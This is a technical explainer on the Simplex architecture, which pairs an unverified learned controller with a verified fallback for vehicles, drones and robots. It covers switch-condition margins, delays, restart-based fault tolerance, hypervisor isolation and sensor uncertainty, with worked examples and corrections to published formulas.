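A verification program usually finds only part of the recoverable region, and the AC's commands may take the plant into the rest. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore extend the proved region while the machine runs. When the AC proposes a command that would take the plant outside this region, their program follows the RC's behaviour from the resulting state and a small neighbourhood around it. If the RC brings the plant back into the proved region without passing through an unsafe state, or keeps it forever in a new safe region, the program adds all the states along the way to the proved region. If it cannot prove this within a set number of steps, it treats the state as unsafe.

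In the example with the number x, the AC's goal is to keep x as high as possible. At x = 2 it commands "up", which would raise x to 4, outside the proved interval from −1 to 2. From 4, the RC commands "down" twice to return x to 2, so the interval expands to include all values from −1 to 4.

The next step up leads to 6, where the RC fails. It has no rule for values of 5 or more, so it lets x rise past the limit of 8. To repair the RC, the program searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the proved interval. It finds "down, down", checks it and adds it to the RC's rules. A second repair extends the proved interval to 8, the edge of the safe set.

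Both steps preserve the proof, because the program adds a state only after showing that recovery from it works. But the repair changes the controller that engineers reviewed before the machine went into service, so the program that writes and checks the patches must be as trustworthy as the RC. The program also needs a powerful onboard computer. Without one, the machine can switch to the RC as usual and record the states for later analysis.

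### NASA's fixed-wing example

Slagel and colleagues give a complete RC with an explicit solution in their example of a drone in a circular airspace. When the monitor finds the drone outside the inner circle, the RC turns it left at a constant rate until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there. The RC calculates the length of both stages at handover, so it does not have to detect when the drone faces the centre, a moment that a periodic check could miss.

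Suppose the drone's speed never exceeds 20 metres per second on either axis, the RC turns it at 0.2 radians per second (about 11 degrees), and the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds. The highest possible speed is then √(20² + 20²), or 28.3 metres per second, and the other quantities follow:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drift before the monitor notices | 28.3 × 0.5 | 14 m |
| Radius of the turn | 28.3 / 0.2 | 141 m |
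| Least width of the warning ring | 14 + 2 × 141 | 297 m |
| Lower limit on the inner radius | 2 × (20 + 20) / 0.2 | 400 m |

The limit on the inner radius prevents the drone's turning circle from enclosing the centre of the airspace. If the circle enclosed the centre, the drone would keep turning without ever facing it. With the smallest permitted values, the airspace extends 697 metres from its centre.

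The paper uses the whole airspace as the carry-over condition. It calls the inner circle G, but here G still means the carry-over condition. Premise 3 then fails for a drone heading outwards at the outer edge, which is also the case where premise 2 fails as printed. At full speed, the left turn takes this drone to about 853 metres from the centre, 156 metres outside the airspace, before it starts to come back.

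The paper's argument about distances supports a smaller G, in which the drone is outside the inner circle by no more than the drift distance of 14 metres. All points on the turning circle are within 283 metres of the point where the turn begins, so the drone stays within 400 + 14 + 283 metres of the centre, the distance to the edge of the airspace. The straight flight to the centre cannot leave the airspace either, because a straight line between two points of a disc stays inside it. With this G, premise 3 holds for the turn and the flight back, and the monitored AC has to ensure only that the drone is no more than 14 metres outside the inner circle at handover.

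An RC that always turns left needs the full width of the ring, though Slagel and colleagues call that width a generous bound. If the drone is flying clockwise along the inner circle, the centre is on its right, and a left turn takes it outwards through half a circle. If the RC turned towards the better side instead, the worst case would be a drone flying straight outwards, and a ring about 179 metres wide would be enough. Its designers would have to prove two cases instead of one, but the AC would get a larger share of the same airspace.

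### What the proof takes as given

All these proofs are about a model, and Jäger and colleagues measured how much that matters. Their model of the robot includes its position, heading and speed but not wheel slip, motor delays or acceleration limits. In simulations using the model's equations, the robot stayed within 1 metre of the path when the decision module looked one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. With the same setting, it strayed up to 3.3 metres in a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and up to 11.4 metres on real ground.

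They restored safety by making the decision module look further ahead, so that it switched earlier. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, each of the two RCs kept the real robot within 1 metre when used alone, but the robot strayed up to 1.11 metres when the system could switch between them. With 0.75 seconds, the largest deviation was 0.68 metres. This margin comes from experiments on one robot, so it does not extend the proof. Jäger and colleagues propose adding the missing physics to the model instead.

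The proof also depends on the strength of the actuators. The fixed-wing drone has to bank at 30 degrees to turn at 0.2 radians per second at full speed. If it can bank at only 20 degrees, its turning radius grows from 141 to 224 metres, and the ring has to be 462 metres wide instead of 297.

A hardware fault can make the reversionary controller (RC) fail as well as the advanced controller (AC). In their fault tests, Jäger and colleagues reversed the AC's steering command and left the motors, the sensors and the RC intact. This is the kind of fault the Simplex architecture is designed to handle. The RC's safety proof assumes two working wheels, so a robot with a seized wheel needs a different argument.

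A safety proof needs an upper limit on disturbances. In the earlier example, where the rate is −x + x³, any interval narrower than −1 to 1 is safe. If a disturbance can add up to 0.3 to the rate in either direction, the widest safe interval shrinks to about −0.79 to 0.79. If it can add more than 0.385, no interval around zero is safe. For the drone, a steady wind of 5 metres per second would add about 79 metres during half a turn, which the 297-metre ring does not allow for. Adhikary and Dey include random noise in their model of the plant, but their conditions for the ellipsoid have no term for it. Even with such a term, no region of limited size could be certain to contain the plant's state, because their noise is Gaussian and has no upper limit.

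When other vehicles are present, the engineer has to assume limits on what they do. The drone that follows a leader is safe at 10 metres per second only because the leader never flies slower. If the leader slows to 8, the drone closes a 30-metre gap in 15 seconds, even though the RC has worked as designed. In another of Slagel and colleagues' examples, the RC avoids an oncoming aircraft by moving sideways, and the proof holds only if the other aircraft stays on its course, which it may not do if it has its own RC.

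Finally, the RC has to end in a state the plant can maintain indefinitely, because [β∗]S covers runs of any length. A car can stand still, but a fixed-wing drone can't do so in the air, and the RC in NASA's example ends when the drone reaches the centre of the airspace. If the AC is still unfit to fly, another controller has to make the drone circle or land, and the engineer has to prove that controller safe too. The drone's model also omits fuel and battery charge, so circling for ever would count as safe in the proof.

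### A proof for small deviations only

Many fallbacks are linear controllers, which multiply the measured deviation from equilibrium by a fixed matrix to get the command. The mathematics is well understood, but it applies only where the plant behaves almost linearly and the actuators can deliver the full command. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) use such a fallback with a reinforcement-learning policy that chooses both a command and how long to hold it. The fallback takes over when a simple prediction puts a critical quantity, such as a pendulum's angle, beyond a threshold.

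Their main proposition concerns V = xᵀPx. If T is the matrix that takes the state from one update of the fallback to the next, V never rises, whatever the state, exactly when

P − TᵀPT is positive semidefinite

The proposition holds for the linearised plant and for commands within the actuators' limits. Haroon and colleagues checked the condition numerically for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone moving in a vertical plane, and all three satisfied it.

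Even for these three, the result is weaker than premise 3. V can fall while the angle grows, just as a swinging pendulum can lose energy to friction while it is still on the way up. To rule out a dangerous angle, the fallback would have to take over inside a region V ≤ c that contains only safe angles, but here the predicted angle determines when it takes over. The threshold also does not guarantee that the command stays within the actuators' limits. It limits the part of the command that responds to the angle, but a pendulum that is also swinging outwards fast may need more torque than the motor can supply. Haroon and colleagues state both restrictions in an appendix, although their introduction calls each intervention "provably unsaturated". They also derive a result for the nonlinear plant, but it requires continuous feedback and holds only close to equilibrium.

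Their fourth plant, a drone with full three-dimensional motion, fails the condition. To meet it, the fallback would have to update at least about every 0.037 seconds, but it updates every 0.04. In the linear model, some deviations then grow by a factor of 1.19 at each update, or tenfold in about half a second. Haroon and colleagues deliberately chose this case to see how the learned policy would perform without the certificate, and they note that faster updates or a redesigned fallback could restore the certificate locally. When they flew the drone with the linear controller alone at this interval, their measure of its rotation rate was 7.23, compared with 0.190 under the learned policy. The learned policy also coped with changes of 30 percent in the drone's mass and with disturbances to its thrust. The fallback was never triggered in the learned policy's tests, so they provide evidence about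 the AC but not the RC.

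## The switch condition: why the advanced controller can stay unverified

Premise 2 is the only premise that mentions the AC. It requires the AC to keep the plant safe until the next check and to leave it recoverable if M is false at that check. An engineer can prove this without reading the AC's code, because the proof can cover every sequence of commands that any controller could issue between two checks. The proof needs limits on how far those commands can move the plant in that time. "Unverified" therefore means that the engineer assumes nothing about the AC except a few physical limits.

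### Covering every behaviour at once

In the braking example from Slagel and colleagues, a vehicle with position s and speed v must stop short of a limit. They describe its motion under the AC as

s′ = v, v′ = f, where f ≤ A

They never specify the function f, which stands for whatever acceleration the AC chooses from moment to moment. Suppose a check succeeds when the vehicle is at position s₀ and moving forwards at speed v₀. After t seconds,

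v ≤ v₀ + At

s ≤ s₀ + v₀t + At²/2

These inequalities hold whether the AC is a careful driver, a badly trained neural network, a random number generator or a malicious program that accelerates as hard as it can after each successful check. The malicious program reaches the highest speed and the farthest position that the inequalities allow, so the engineer has to examine only that case. If the RC can still save the vehicle after τ seconds of full acceleration, it can save it after anything else the AC might have done.

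Testing gives evidence only about the situations the testers tried. The inequalities involve no probabilities, so the engineer doesn't need to know how often the advanced controller fails or whether its failures are independent.

The model must also rule out sudden jumps in the state. In the NASA definition, the monitor's test and stopwatch apply to continuous motion but not to instantaneous assignments. If α contained the assignment "set the speed to 50", no margin would be wide enough, and premise 2 would be false. The braking example has no such jumps because the AC chooses only the acceleration, and the speed follows from the laws of motion.

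### The braking example in numbers

Let the limit be L = 100 metres from the start. The AC can accelerate the vehicle by at most A = 4 metres per second squared, the RC brakes at the same rate, and the monitor checks every τ = 0.5 seconds. The carry-over condition is

G: s ≤ L/2 and v ≤ √(AL)

which is 50 metres and 20 metres per second. Braking from 20 metres per second takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres, so the RC can stop the vehicle within the limit from every state in G.

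The switch condition has to be stricter, because the AC may go on accelerating for half a second after a successful check:

M: v ≤ √(AL) − Aτ and s ≤ (√(AL) − Aτ)²/(2A)

This is 18 metres per second and 18²/8 = 40.5 metres. In the worst case, the vehicle is exactly at both limits when the monitor checks:

| Moment | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The check succeeds | 40.5 m | 18 m/s |
| Next check, after 0.5 s of full acceleration | 40.5 + 9 + 0.5 = 50 m | 20 m/s |
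| The RC has stopped the vehicle | 50 + 50 = 100 m | 0 |

The vehicle stops exactly at the limit. If the advanced controller accelerates less or the monitor checks sooner, the vehicle is slower and farther from the limit at handover. This establishes premise 2.

A designer might be tempted to have the monitor check G itself, since G describes states from which the RC is known to succeed. A vehicle at 50 metres and 20 metres per second would then pass the check. Half a second later it could be at 60.5 metres and 22 metres per second, and it would stop at 121 metres. The error grows quickly with the sampling interval:

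| Sampling interval | Highest speed in M | Farthest position in M | Stopping point if the monitor checks G instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 19.6 m/s | 48.0 m | 104 m |
| 0.5 s | 18 m/s | 40.5 m | 121 m |
| 1 s | 16 m/s | 32 m | 144 m |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | 18 m | 196 m |
| 5 s | 0 | 0 | 400 m |

At an interval of 5 seconds, which is √(L/A), the AC may take over only when the vehicle is stationary at the start. With any longer interval, M is empty, because full acceleration could take even that vehicle out of G before the next check. Slagel and colleagues report that while working on the proof, they discovered that τ needed a limit.

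The M above differs from the published one in two places. Both the paper and the conference slides by Slagel and colleagues give the position limit as (√(AL) − τ)²/2, which subtracts a time from a speed and is correct only if A = 1. With the numbers used here, the formula gives 190 metres, so the AC could still be in control when the vehicle crossed the 100-metre limit.

The published speed limit is √(AL), without the −Aτ. Taken alone, this is too high. A vehicle at 40.5 metres and 20 metres per second would pass the check, reach 22 metres per second at 51 metres, and stop at 111.5 metres. But NASA's vehicle starts from rest at s = 0, so it can't be in that state. With acceleration of at most A, its speed always satisfies

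v² ≤ 2As

and at 40.5 metres it can be going no faster than 18 metres per second. The published speed limit is therefore sufficient if the proof also includes this inequality as an invariant. The engineer has to state it explicitly, for example as part of M, because premise 2 applies to any state in which S and M are true, however the plant got there. The inequality also assumes that the vehicle never backs up past its starting point. If it reversed 9.5 metres and took a run-up, it could reach 40.5 metres at 20 metres per second after all. The version of M with −Aτ needs no such history.

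### Where the limits come from

The proof assumes that the motor can accelerate the vehicle at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the motor can deliver 6, a vehicle that passes the check at 40.5 metres and 18 metres per second can be at 50.25 metres and 21 metres per second half a second later, and the RC then stops it at 105.4 metres. This can happen even when the monitor and the RC both work as designed, because the engineer gave them the wrong acceleration limit.

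This limit has to come from the hardware or from a trusted component outside the AC. The motor, for example, may be too weak to accelerate even the empty vehicle at more than 4 metres per second squared. Otherwise, the designers can add a clamp, a short piece of trusted software that limits every command to the permitted range before it reaches the actuators. The AC's test record isn't enough, because relying on the fact that the network never commanded more than 4 in testing would require verifying the network.

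The clamp then needs verification of its own, and it is easy to get wrong. A faulty network can output the special value "not a number", for which every comparison is false. A clamp written as "if the command is greater than 4, send 4" will pass this value to the motor.

A clamp also limits only the command, but the proof depends on a limit on the motion. On a 10 percent downhill slope, gravity adds about 1 metre per second squared to the acceleration and reduces the braking by the same amount. The vehicle in the example then stops about 120 metres from the start, although no command exceeded 4. The engineer has to account for the steepest slope in both the acceleration and braking figures or keep the vehicle off such slopes.

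*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this arrangement as a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller proposes commands, and the monitor decides whether that controller may continue to act on the plant. In the braking example, A and τ limit this authority, because each successful check allows the AC to add at most Aτ, or 2 metres per second, to the vehicle's speed.

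### The price of a simple switch condition

The M in the braking example consists of two fixed limits, so it is easy to check and prove correct. But it also takes control from the AC in many states where the vehicle is in no danger. At 5 metres per second, the AC loses control at 40.5 metres, although the vehicle could stop in just over 3 metres.

A better condition calculates the worst case for the vehicle's actual speed. Over one sampling interval, the vehicle travels at most vτ + Aτ²/2 and reaches at most v + Aτ, and then the RC has to stop it from that speed. The AC may therefore stay in charge while

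s + vτ + Aτ²/2 + (v + Aτ)²/(2A) ≤ L

which simplifies to

s + v²/(2A) + 2vτ + Aτ² ≤ L

The term v²/(2A) is the ordinary stopping distance, and 2vτ + Aτ² is the cost of the delay. At 5 metres per second the delay costs 6 metres. The two conditions allow the AC to run up to these positions:

| Speed | Fixed limits | Worst-case stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 m | 99.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 40.5 m | 90.9 m |
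| 10 m/s | 40.5 m | 76.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 40.5 m | 55.9 m |
| 18 m/s | 40.5 m | 40.5 m |
| 20 m/s | nowhere | 29.0 m |

The conditions agree at 18 metres per second because the fixed limits were designed for a vehicle that accelerates as hard as possible from the start. Such a vehicle reaches 40.5 metres at that speed, so both conditions switch at the same moment. A vehicle that accelerates more gently can travel much further before the second condition switches. For example, a delivery vehicle might have to creep up to a loading bay at 95 metres. The fixed limits would never let the AC do this, but the second condition allows it at 1 metre per second up to 97.9 metres.

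The improvement also requires a new carry-over condition, because a vehicle at 90 metres is outside the old G. The natural choice is s + v²/(2A) ≤ L, which means that the vehicle can still stop in time. This is the braking barrier from the previous section, so premise 3 remains easy to prove. The AC remains unverified, because the engineer has only calculated more carefully what any AC could do.

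Different rates of acceleration and braking are no obstacle either. If the AC can accelerate the vehicle by at most a and the RC brakes at b, the condition becomes

s + vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) ≤ L

### Two examples with other aircraft

The drone that follows a leader, described in the previous section, shows how easily a margin can go wrong. Both drones fly at between V_min and V_max, and the follower must stay more than D behind the leader. The AC may choose any speed in that range, so the worst case is a follower at V_max behind a leader at V_min. Writing ΔV for the difference between the two speeds, the follower gains ΔV × τ before the monitor notices and another ΔV²/(2A) while the RC slows it down. The AC may therefore stay in charge only while the gap is greater than

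D + ΔV × τ + ΔV²/(2A)

For speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, a check every second and a required spacing of 10 metres, this distance is 10 + 10 + 25 = 45 metres.

The draft paper by Slagel and colleagues gives a different threshold:

D + ΔV × T − AT²/2, where T = τ + ΔV/A

With the same numbers, T is 6 seconds and the threshold is 10 + 60 − 36 = 34 metres. Suppose the monitor checks when the gap is just over 34 metres. A second later the gap is about 24 metres, and the follower gains another 25 metres on the leader while braking. That is about a metre more than the gap, so the drones collide.

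The printed formula treats the follower as braking for all 6 seconds. The follower actually starts braking only when the monitor detects the problem, a second after the check, and it needs only 5 seconds to match the leader's speed. The formula simplifies to D + ΔV²/(2A) − Aτ²/2, so the threshold falls as the monitor gets slower. With a check every 2 seconds, the threshold is 31 metres, but the follower needs 55. Replacing T² with (T − τ)² gives the correct value of 45 metres for the original numbers, so the error may be a small slip in writing down the formula.

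This check covers the printed draft, not the machine-checked proof. A sound prover could not have accepted this threshold, just as it could not have accepted the printed premise 2, so the version that Slagel and colleagues verified must differ somewhere. The difference may be more than a misprint, because the draft also requires τ to be no more than ΔV/A, the interval at which the printed threshold falls to D. The correct condition needs no such limit, since a slower monitor only requires a larger gap. The slides for Slagel and colleagues' conference talk name the example but give no formula for it. The proof files in NASA's public library are therefore a better source for this condition than the draft.

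The conflict-avoidance example in the same draft holds up. Two drones fly towards each other along a line, each at no more than V_max. They must always be more than D apart either along the line or sideways. The RC keeps the forward speed and accelerates sideways at A, so it needs √(2D/A) seconds to move D to the side. In that time and in the τ seconds before the monitor notices, the drones approach each other at up to 2V_max. The AC may therefore fly while the distance between the approaching drones is greater than

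D + 2V_max(τ + √(2D/A))

The slides repeat this formula. For a required separation of 50 metres, a maximum speed of 20 metres per second, a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a check every second, the threshold is 50 + 40 × (1 + 5) = 290 metres. The one-second interval between checks accounts for 40 of those metres.

This proof also assumes limits on the AC. In the model, the AC can move the drone only along the line, so the drone has no sideways speed at handover. Suppose it is drifting left at 5 metres per second when the RC begins to push it right. The RC has to cancel the drift first, and the separation falls to about 32 metres. If a real AC can steer sideways, the engineer has to limit the drone's sideways speed and allow for it in the threshold, or design an RC that chooses the better side.

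### Finding the margin for other machines

The braking vehicle has a simple formula for its worst case, but most machines do not. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable region by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step. In the braking example, the speed inside G is at most 20 metres per second, so in half a second the position can increase by at most 10 metres and the speed by at most 2 metres per second. Subtracting these amounts from G gives limits of 40 metres and 18 metres per second, which is only half a metre more conservative than the exact calculation. The 14-metre drift allowance for the fixed-wing drone in the previous section came from the same method.

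The fastest change must cover every state that the plant can reach before the next check. Mehmood and colleagues use a function h that is positive where the RC can recover, which is the opposite sign from the barrier B in the previous section. They calculate the fastest rate at which any command could reduce h in the current state, multiply it by the time step, and switch if h is smaller than the result. But the rate can increase during the step. For the braking vehicle, let

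h = L − s − v²/(2A)

Full acceleration reduces h at the rate 2v, so this test allows for a loss of 2vτ. But the vehicle speeds up during the interval, so the actual loss is 2vτ + Aτ². At 5 metres per second, the test lets the AC continue to 91.9 metres instead of 90.9, and the vehicle stops 1 metre beyond the limit. The missing Aτ² shrinks quickly as the interval shortens and is only 1 centimetre for a check every 0.05 seconds. Even so, Mehmood and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the next state is recoverable, and the test as written does not guarantee this.

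A later paper by some of the same researchers, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022), includes the missing term. Their design uses a Taylor expansion to predict h at the end of the control period from its present value and rates of change, then subtracts the largest possible prediction error. The AC keeps control only if the result is positive and each state variable is far enough from its limits to stay within them for one more period.

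Their monitor also examines the command that the AC has just proposed, which the plant will follow until the next decision. For a proposed acceleration u, the braking vehicle's h after τ seconds is

h − v(1 + u/A)τ − u(1 + u/A)τ²/2

If u is 4, this gives the worst case already calculated. But a vehicle that coasts at 5 metres per second (u = 0) may continue to 94.4 metres, compared with 90.9 when the monitor must allow for any command. The AC can stay unverified because the monitor uses only its output, regardless of how the AC computed it. However, the designers must make sure that the command stays constant until the next check. They also need an accurate model of the command's effect, because an error in the model now directly causes an error in the margin.

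Damare and colleagues' proof also has a gap. It treats the predicted value of h at the end of the period as a lower limit for the whole period, but h can fall below zero and rise again before the end. For example, a drone could start and end the period outside a no-fly zone but cut across its corner in between. The monitor can avoid this problem by using the lowest predicted value of h during the period.

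They applied the design to a microgrid, a small local power network that can run independently of the main grid. The AC was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to control voltage, and the RC was a droop controller, a simple type long used in power systems. In simulations for the later journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, the monitor switched away from an unsafe AC on average only a few control periods before it would have violated safety. The system also stayed safe when attackers interfered with the neural network, and when the monitor had only an approximate model with a known error limit. The average shows that a safe margin doesn't have to be wide, although it must cover the worst case.

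### Computing the reachable states during operation

A monitor can also recalculate the worst case at each check. It computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach from the current state before the next check, under any command within the AC's limits. The AC may continue if this set avoids all unsafe states and lies inside the recoverable region.

For the braking vehicle at 60 metres and 10 metres per second, with braking by the AC also limited to 4 metres per second squared, the possible positions after half a second range from 64.5 to 65.5 metres, and the possible speeds from 8 to 12 metres per second. In the worst case, the vehicle is at 65.5 metres and moving at 12 metres per second. The RC needs 18 metres to stop it, so it would stop at 83.5 metres and the check succeeds. If the vehicle started at 80 metres with the same speed, it would stop at 103.5 metres in the worst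 case, so the monitor would switch to the RC.

This method adapts to the situation, so it can leave the AC in control more often than limits fixed in advance. Rounding the sets outwards can only make the monitor switch too early. But according to Jäger and colleagues, accurate methods for nonlinear systems are usually too slow to run on board, and guaranteeing that they finish in time on a small computer is a major challenge.

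If the computation doesn't finish in time, the monitor should treat M as false. This is safe because the previous successful check guaranteed that the RC could take over at any moment up to the current deadline. A slow computation therefore reduces performance but not safety, provided that the decision module stops waiting at the deadline. If it keeps waiting while the AC stays in charge, the guarantee expires.

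Jäger and colleagues avoid most of this computation because their decision module predicts only one future state from the AC's proposed command and looks it up in the regions they prepared beforehand.

The 0.75-second look-ahead that kept the real robot safe does not cover every behaviour of the advanced controller. The prediction assumes that the controller will repeat its current command for the full 0.75 seconds, although it issues a new one every 0.05 seconds. The module also checks only the state at the end of the prediction.

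Jäger and colleagues put a neural network in control of a robot without analysing the network, which had learned to imitate a human operator driving the robot by remote control. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the RC intervened three times in three runs on an urban test track, for at most 1.05 seconds each time. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path; the limit was 1 metre. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of each run, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to discontinuities there. Three runs are weak evidence for the margin, especially since a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds had failed in some of their earlier tests.

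### Adding up the delays

In the formulas for M, τ has to cover the whole time from the measurement used in one successful check until the RC's command takes effect after the next check. This includes the interval between checks, the delay before the sensor reading reaches the monitor, the monitor's calculation time, and the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

Suppose the vehicle's monitor still checks every 0.5 seconds, but the measurement is 0.05 seconds old, the calculation takes another 0.05, and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to reach full force, for a total of 0.8 seconds. The limits in M then fall from 18 metres per second and 40.5 metres to 16.8 and 35.3. If the designers kept the old limits, the vehicle could stop at 112 metres. Adding the brakes' delay to τ is somewhat pessimistic, because it treats the vehicle as accelerating until the brakes are fully on, even though the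 motor may stop pushing as soon as the RC takes over. An engineer who needs the extra distance can model that phase separately.

Each delay has to be the longest that can occur, because a single late handover can cause a crash. The average delay can be much shorter. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, the slowest of 81,749 decisions took about 147 times as long as the average. Even that one fitted easily within the control period, but a slower one may be possible, so Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

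## Isolation of the advanced controller and uncertainty about the state

The three premises do not cover computers or sensors. In a real vehicle, both controllers may run under one operating system, and the decision module may use the same camera images as the AC. After proving all three premises, an engineer still has to show that the AC cannot interfere with the other parts and that the decision module can determine the state well enough to test M.

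### What isolation requires

The AC must have no way to send commands to the actuators except through the decision module. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a preprint labelled "Draft v0.5", calls this the no-bypass rule. If a software error gives the AC direct access to the actuators on one journey in 1,000, the proofs do not cover those journeys, and an unverified controller may do anything during them.

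The AC must also be unable to stop or delay the decision module or the RC. It could do this without sending a bad command, for example by crashing the operating system, overwriting the RC's memory or using so much processor time that the RC misses its deadline. Premise 3 doesn't cover these failures because it only describes what happens when the RC runs.

Finally, the decision module must not depend on unverified information from the AC. If it relies on the AC's report that the road is clear, a false report will prevent it from switching to the fallback controller when there is an obstacle.

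### Restarting a shared computer

Early Simplex systems ran the AC, the RC and the decision module on one processor under one operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) points out that this arrangement protects the plant only from faults in the AC's own program. If a faulty device driver crashes the operating system, the RC stops too, however carefully it was verified.

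Their solution was to restart the whole computer. With some optimisation, many embedded computers can restart very quickly, and each restart loads a fresh copy of all the software from read-only memory. The scheme works as follows:

1. In each control cycle, the RC runs first and puts its command in the actuator buffer.
2. The AC runs next and the decision module last. If the AC's command is safe, the decision module replaces the RC's command with it.
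3. When the RC finishes, the computer records the time in a small memory that survives restarts.
4. A checking program wakes at the latest moment by which the RC should have finished. If the record is up to date, it resets the watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer when it runs out.
5. If the RC is late, or if a crash has stopped the checking program too, the watchdog runs out and the computer restarts.
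6. After the restart, another small program compares the records with an external clock and reruns whatever had not finished.

If the AC or the decision module crashes, the RC's command remains in the buffer because of the order of the first two steps.

A restart also uses processor time, because interrupted programs have to begin again. In one of Abdi and colleagues' examples, three programs need 1 unit of time in every 3, 2 in every 8 and 4 in every 22, or about 76 percent of the processor's time. Normally they all meet their deadlines, but if the computer restarts just before time 10, the third program misses its deadline at time 22, even if the restart itself takes no time. Abdi and colleagues also simulated ordinary priority scheduling, and all sets of programs that used less than half of the processor's time could tolerate a restart.

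This approach hides the restart from the plant, which works only if the computer restarts within the slack in the control schedule. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, allow for a longer restart, during which the plant moves without a controller. They assume that the actuators hold the last command they received. From every state in the recoverable region, the RC must then have a command that meets three conditions:

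- After one control cycle, the plant is still in the region, in case the computer keeps working.
- After one control cycle plus a restart, the plant is also in the region, in case the computer crashes.
- S stays true throughout.

The decision module applies the same conditions to the AC's command, because that may be the one the actuators hold when the computer crashes.

Suppose the computer in the braking vehicle from the previous section checks every 0.5 seconds and takes 1 second to restart. In the worst case, the actuators hold a command for full acceleration for 1.5 seconds. The fixed limits in M then fall from 18 metres per second and 40.5 metres to 14 metres per second and 24.5 metres. Jagtap and colleagues note that for some plants and restart times, the region is empty and no suitable RC exists. They tested the design by injecting faults into an inverted pendulum and a laboratory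 helicopter.

Both designs cover only silent failures, in which a fault stops the RC or the decision module from producing output but does not change that output. If the AC overwrites the RC's program with a different one that finishes on time, the watchdog does not detect this. Both designs also need some time without crashes after each restart so that the RC can run. If the AC repeatedly crashes the operating system, the plant may still be safe, but the machine makes little progress.

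*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) addresses such corruption, particularly by attackers, by restarting the computer at planned times. After a restart, the computer runs trusted software until the plant has a reasonable safety margin. It then schedules the next restart and activates the main controller and the external interfaces. This is safe only if an attacker who takes over immediately can neither postpone the restart nor drive the plant out of the recoverable region before trusted software is running again. The second condition is premise 2 with the time between restarts in place of τ, so the margin must be much larger.

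### Separating the controllers on one chip

A more direct solution is to run the RC and the decision module on their own circuit board. System-Level Simplex, a variant from 2009, does this, but a second board adds size, weight and power consumption. Giving the RC its own core on a shared chip is not enough. Abdi and colleagues warn that on most commercial chips, a fault in a core with the highest privileges can change the power and clock settings of the whole chip.

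More recent designs use a type-1 hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and gives each operating system its own part of the machine. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divide a single chip into two domains. The "rich" domain runs neural networks under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, which they consider untrustworthy. The "safe" domain contains the decision module, the RC, and the software for the sensors and actuators. The hypervisor gives the AC no access to the actuators, so the AC can only send its commands to the safe domain.

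Even on separate cores, an AC can slow the RC by filling a shared cache or saturating the connection to memory. The hypervisor therefore divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth for each domain. If the neural network misses a deadline, the safe domain switches to the RC. The hypervisor can also shut down a domain that behaves abnormally and restore it from a trusted backup, so the AC's software can restart while the RC keeps running. Nesti and colleagues tried the architecture on a rotary pendulum and a small rover. They caution that designers must measure the delay between the domains precisely, because it counts towards the delay margin in M.

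Safety standards for road vehicles (ISO 26262) and industrial electronics (IEC 61508) call this kind of separation "freedom from interference". According to *Jiao* (2026), conventional robots built on ROS, a widely used software framework, lack it because they run motor control, perception and the user interface in shared memory. *Jiao* uses a hypervisor that assigns processor cores, memory and devices once, at start-up, so later scheduling decisions cannot delay the controller. In a control loop meant to run 1,000 times a second, isolation made the cycle times much more regular and reduced the extreme delays, which determine the margin in M.

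| Arrangement | What happens to the RC if the AC's operating system crashes | What the safety argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One operating system for everything | It stops. | The whole operating system and every program that can crash it |
| One computer with a watchdog | It stops and comes back after the restart. | Silent failures only, and a plant that can tolerate the restart |
| Two boards | It keeps running. | The second board and its connections to the sensors and actuators |
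| One chip with a hypervisor | It keeps running. | The hypervisor, its configuration and the chip |

A hypervisor does not check whether messages between domains are true. If the AC's domain sends the decision module the wrong position for an obstacle, the message still arrives intact and on time.

### Testing an estimate instead of the state

When a sensor's error has a known limit, the engineer can allow for it by making M stricter. Suppose the braking vehicle's measured position may be wrong by 1 metre and its measured speed by 0.5 metres per second. A vehicle that appears to be at the limits of M may really be at 41.5 metres and 18.5 metres per second. After half a second of full acceleration and a full stop, it would be at about 103.8 metres, beyond the limit of 100. The decision module should therefore test the measurements against 39.5 metres and 17.5 metres per second. M is then true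 in every state consistent with the measurements.

No reasonable margin covers the error when a detector misses an obstacle altogether, such as when a camera system fails to see a parked lorry. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that perception software report "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions fail, so that other components do not treat a guess as a fact. A decision module can then treat M as false. But this works only if the software detects the problem, and a neural network can miss an obstacle with high confidence.

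### A verified detector for obstacles

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex idea to perception. It reviews four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

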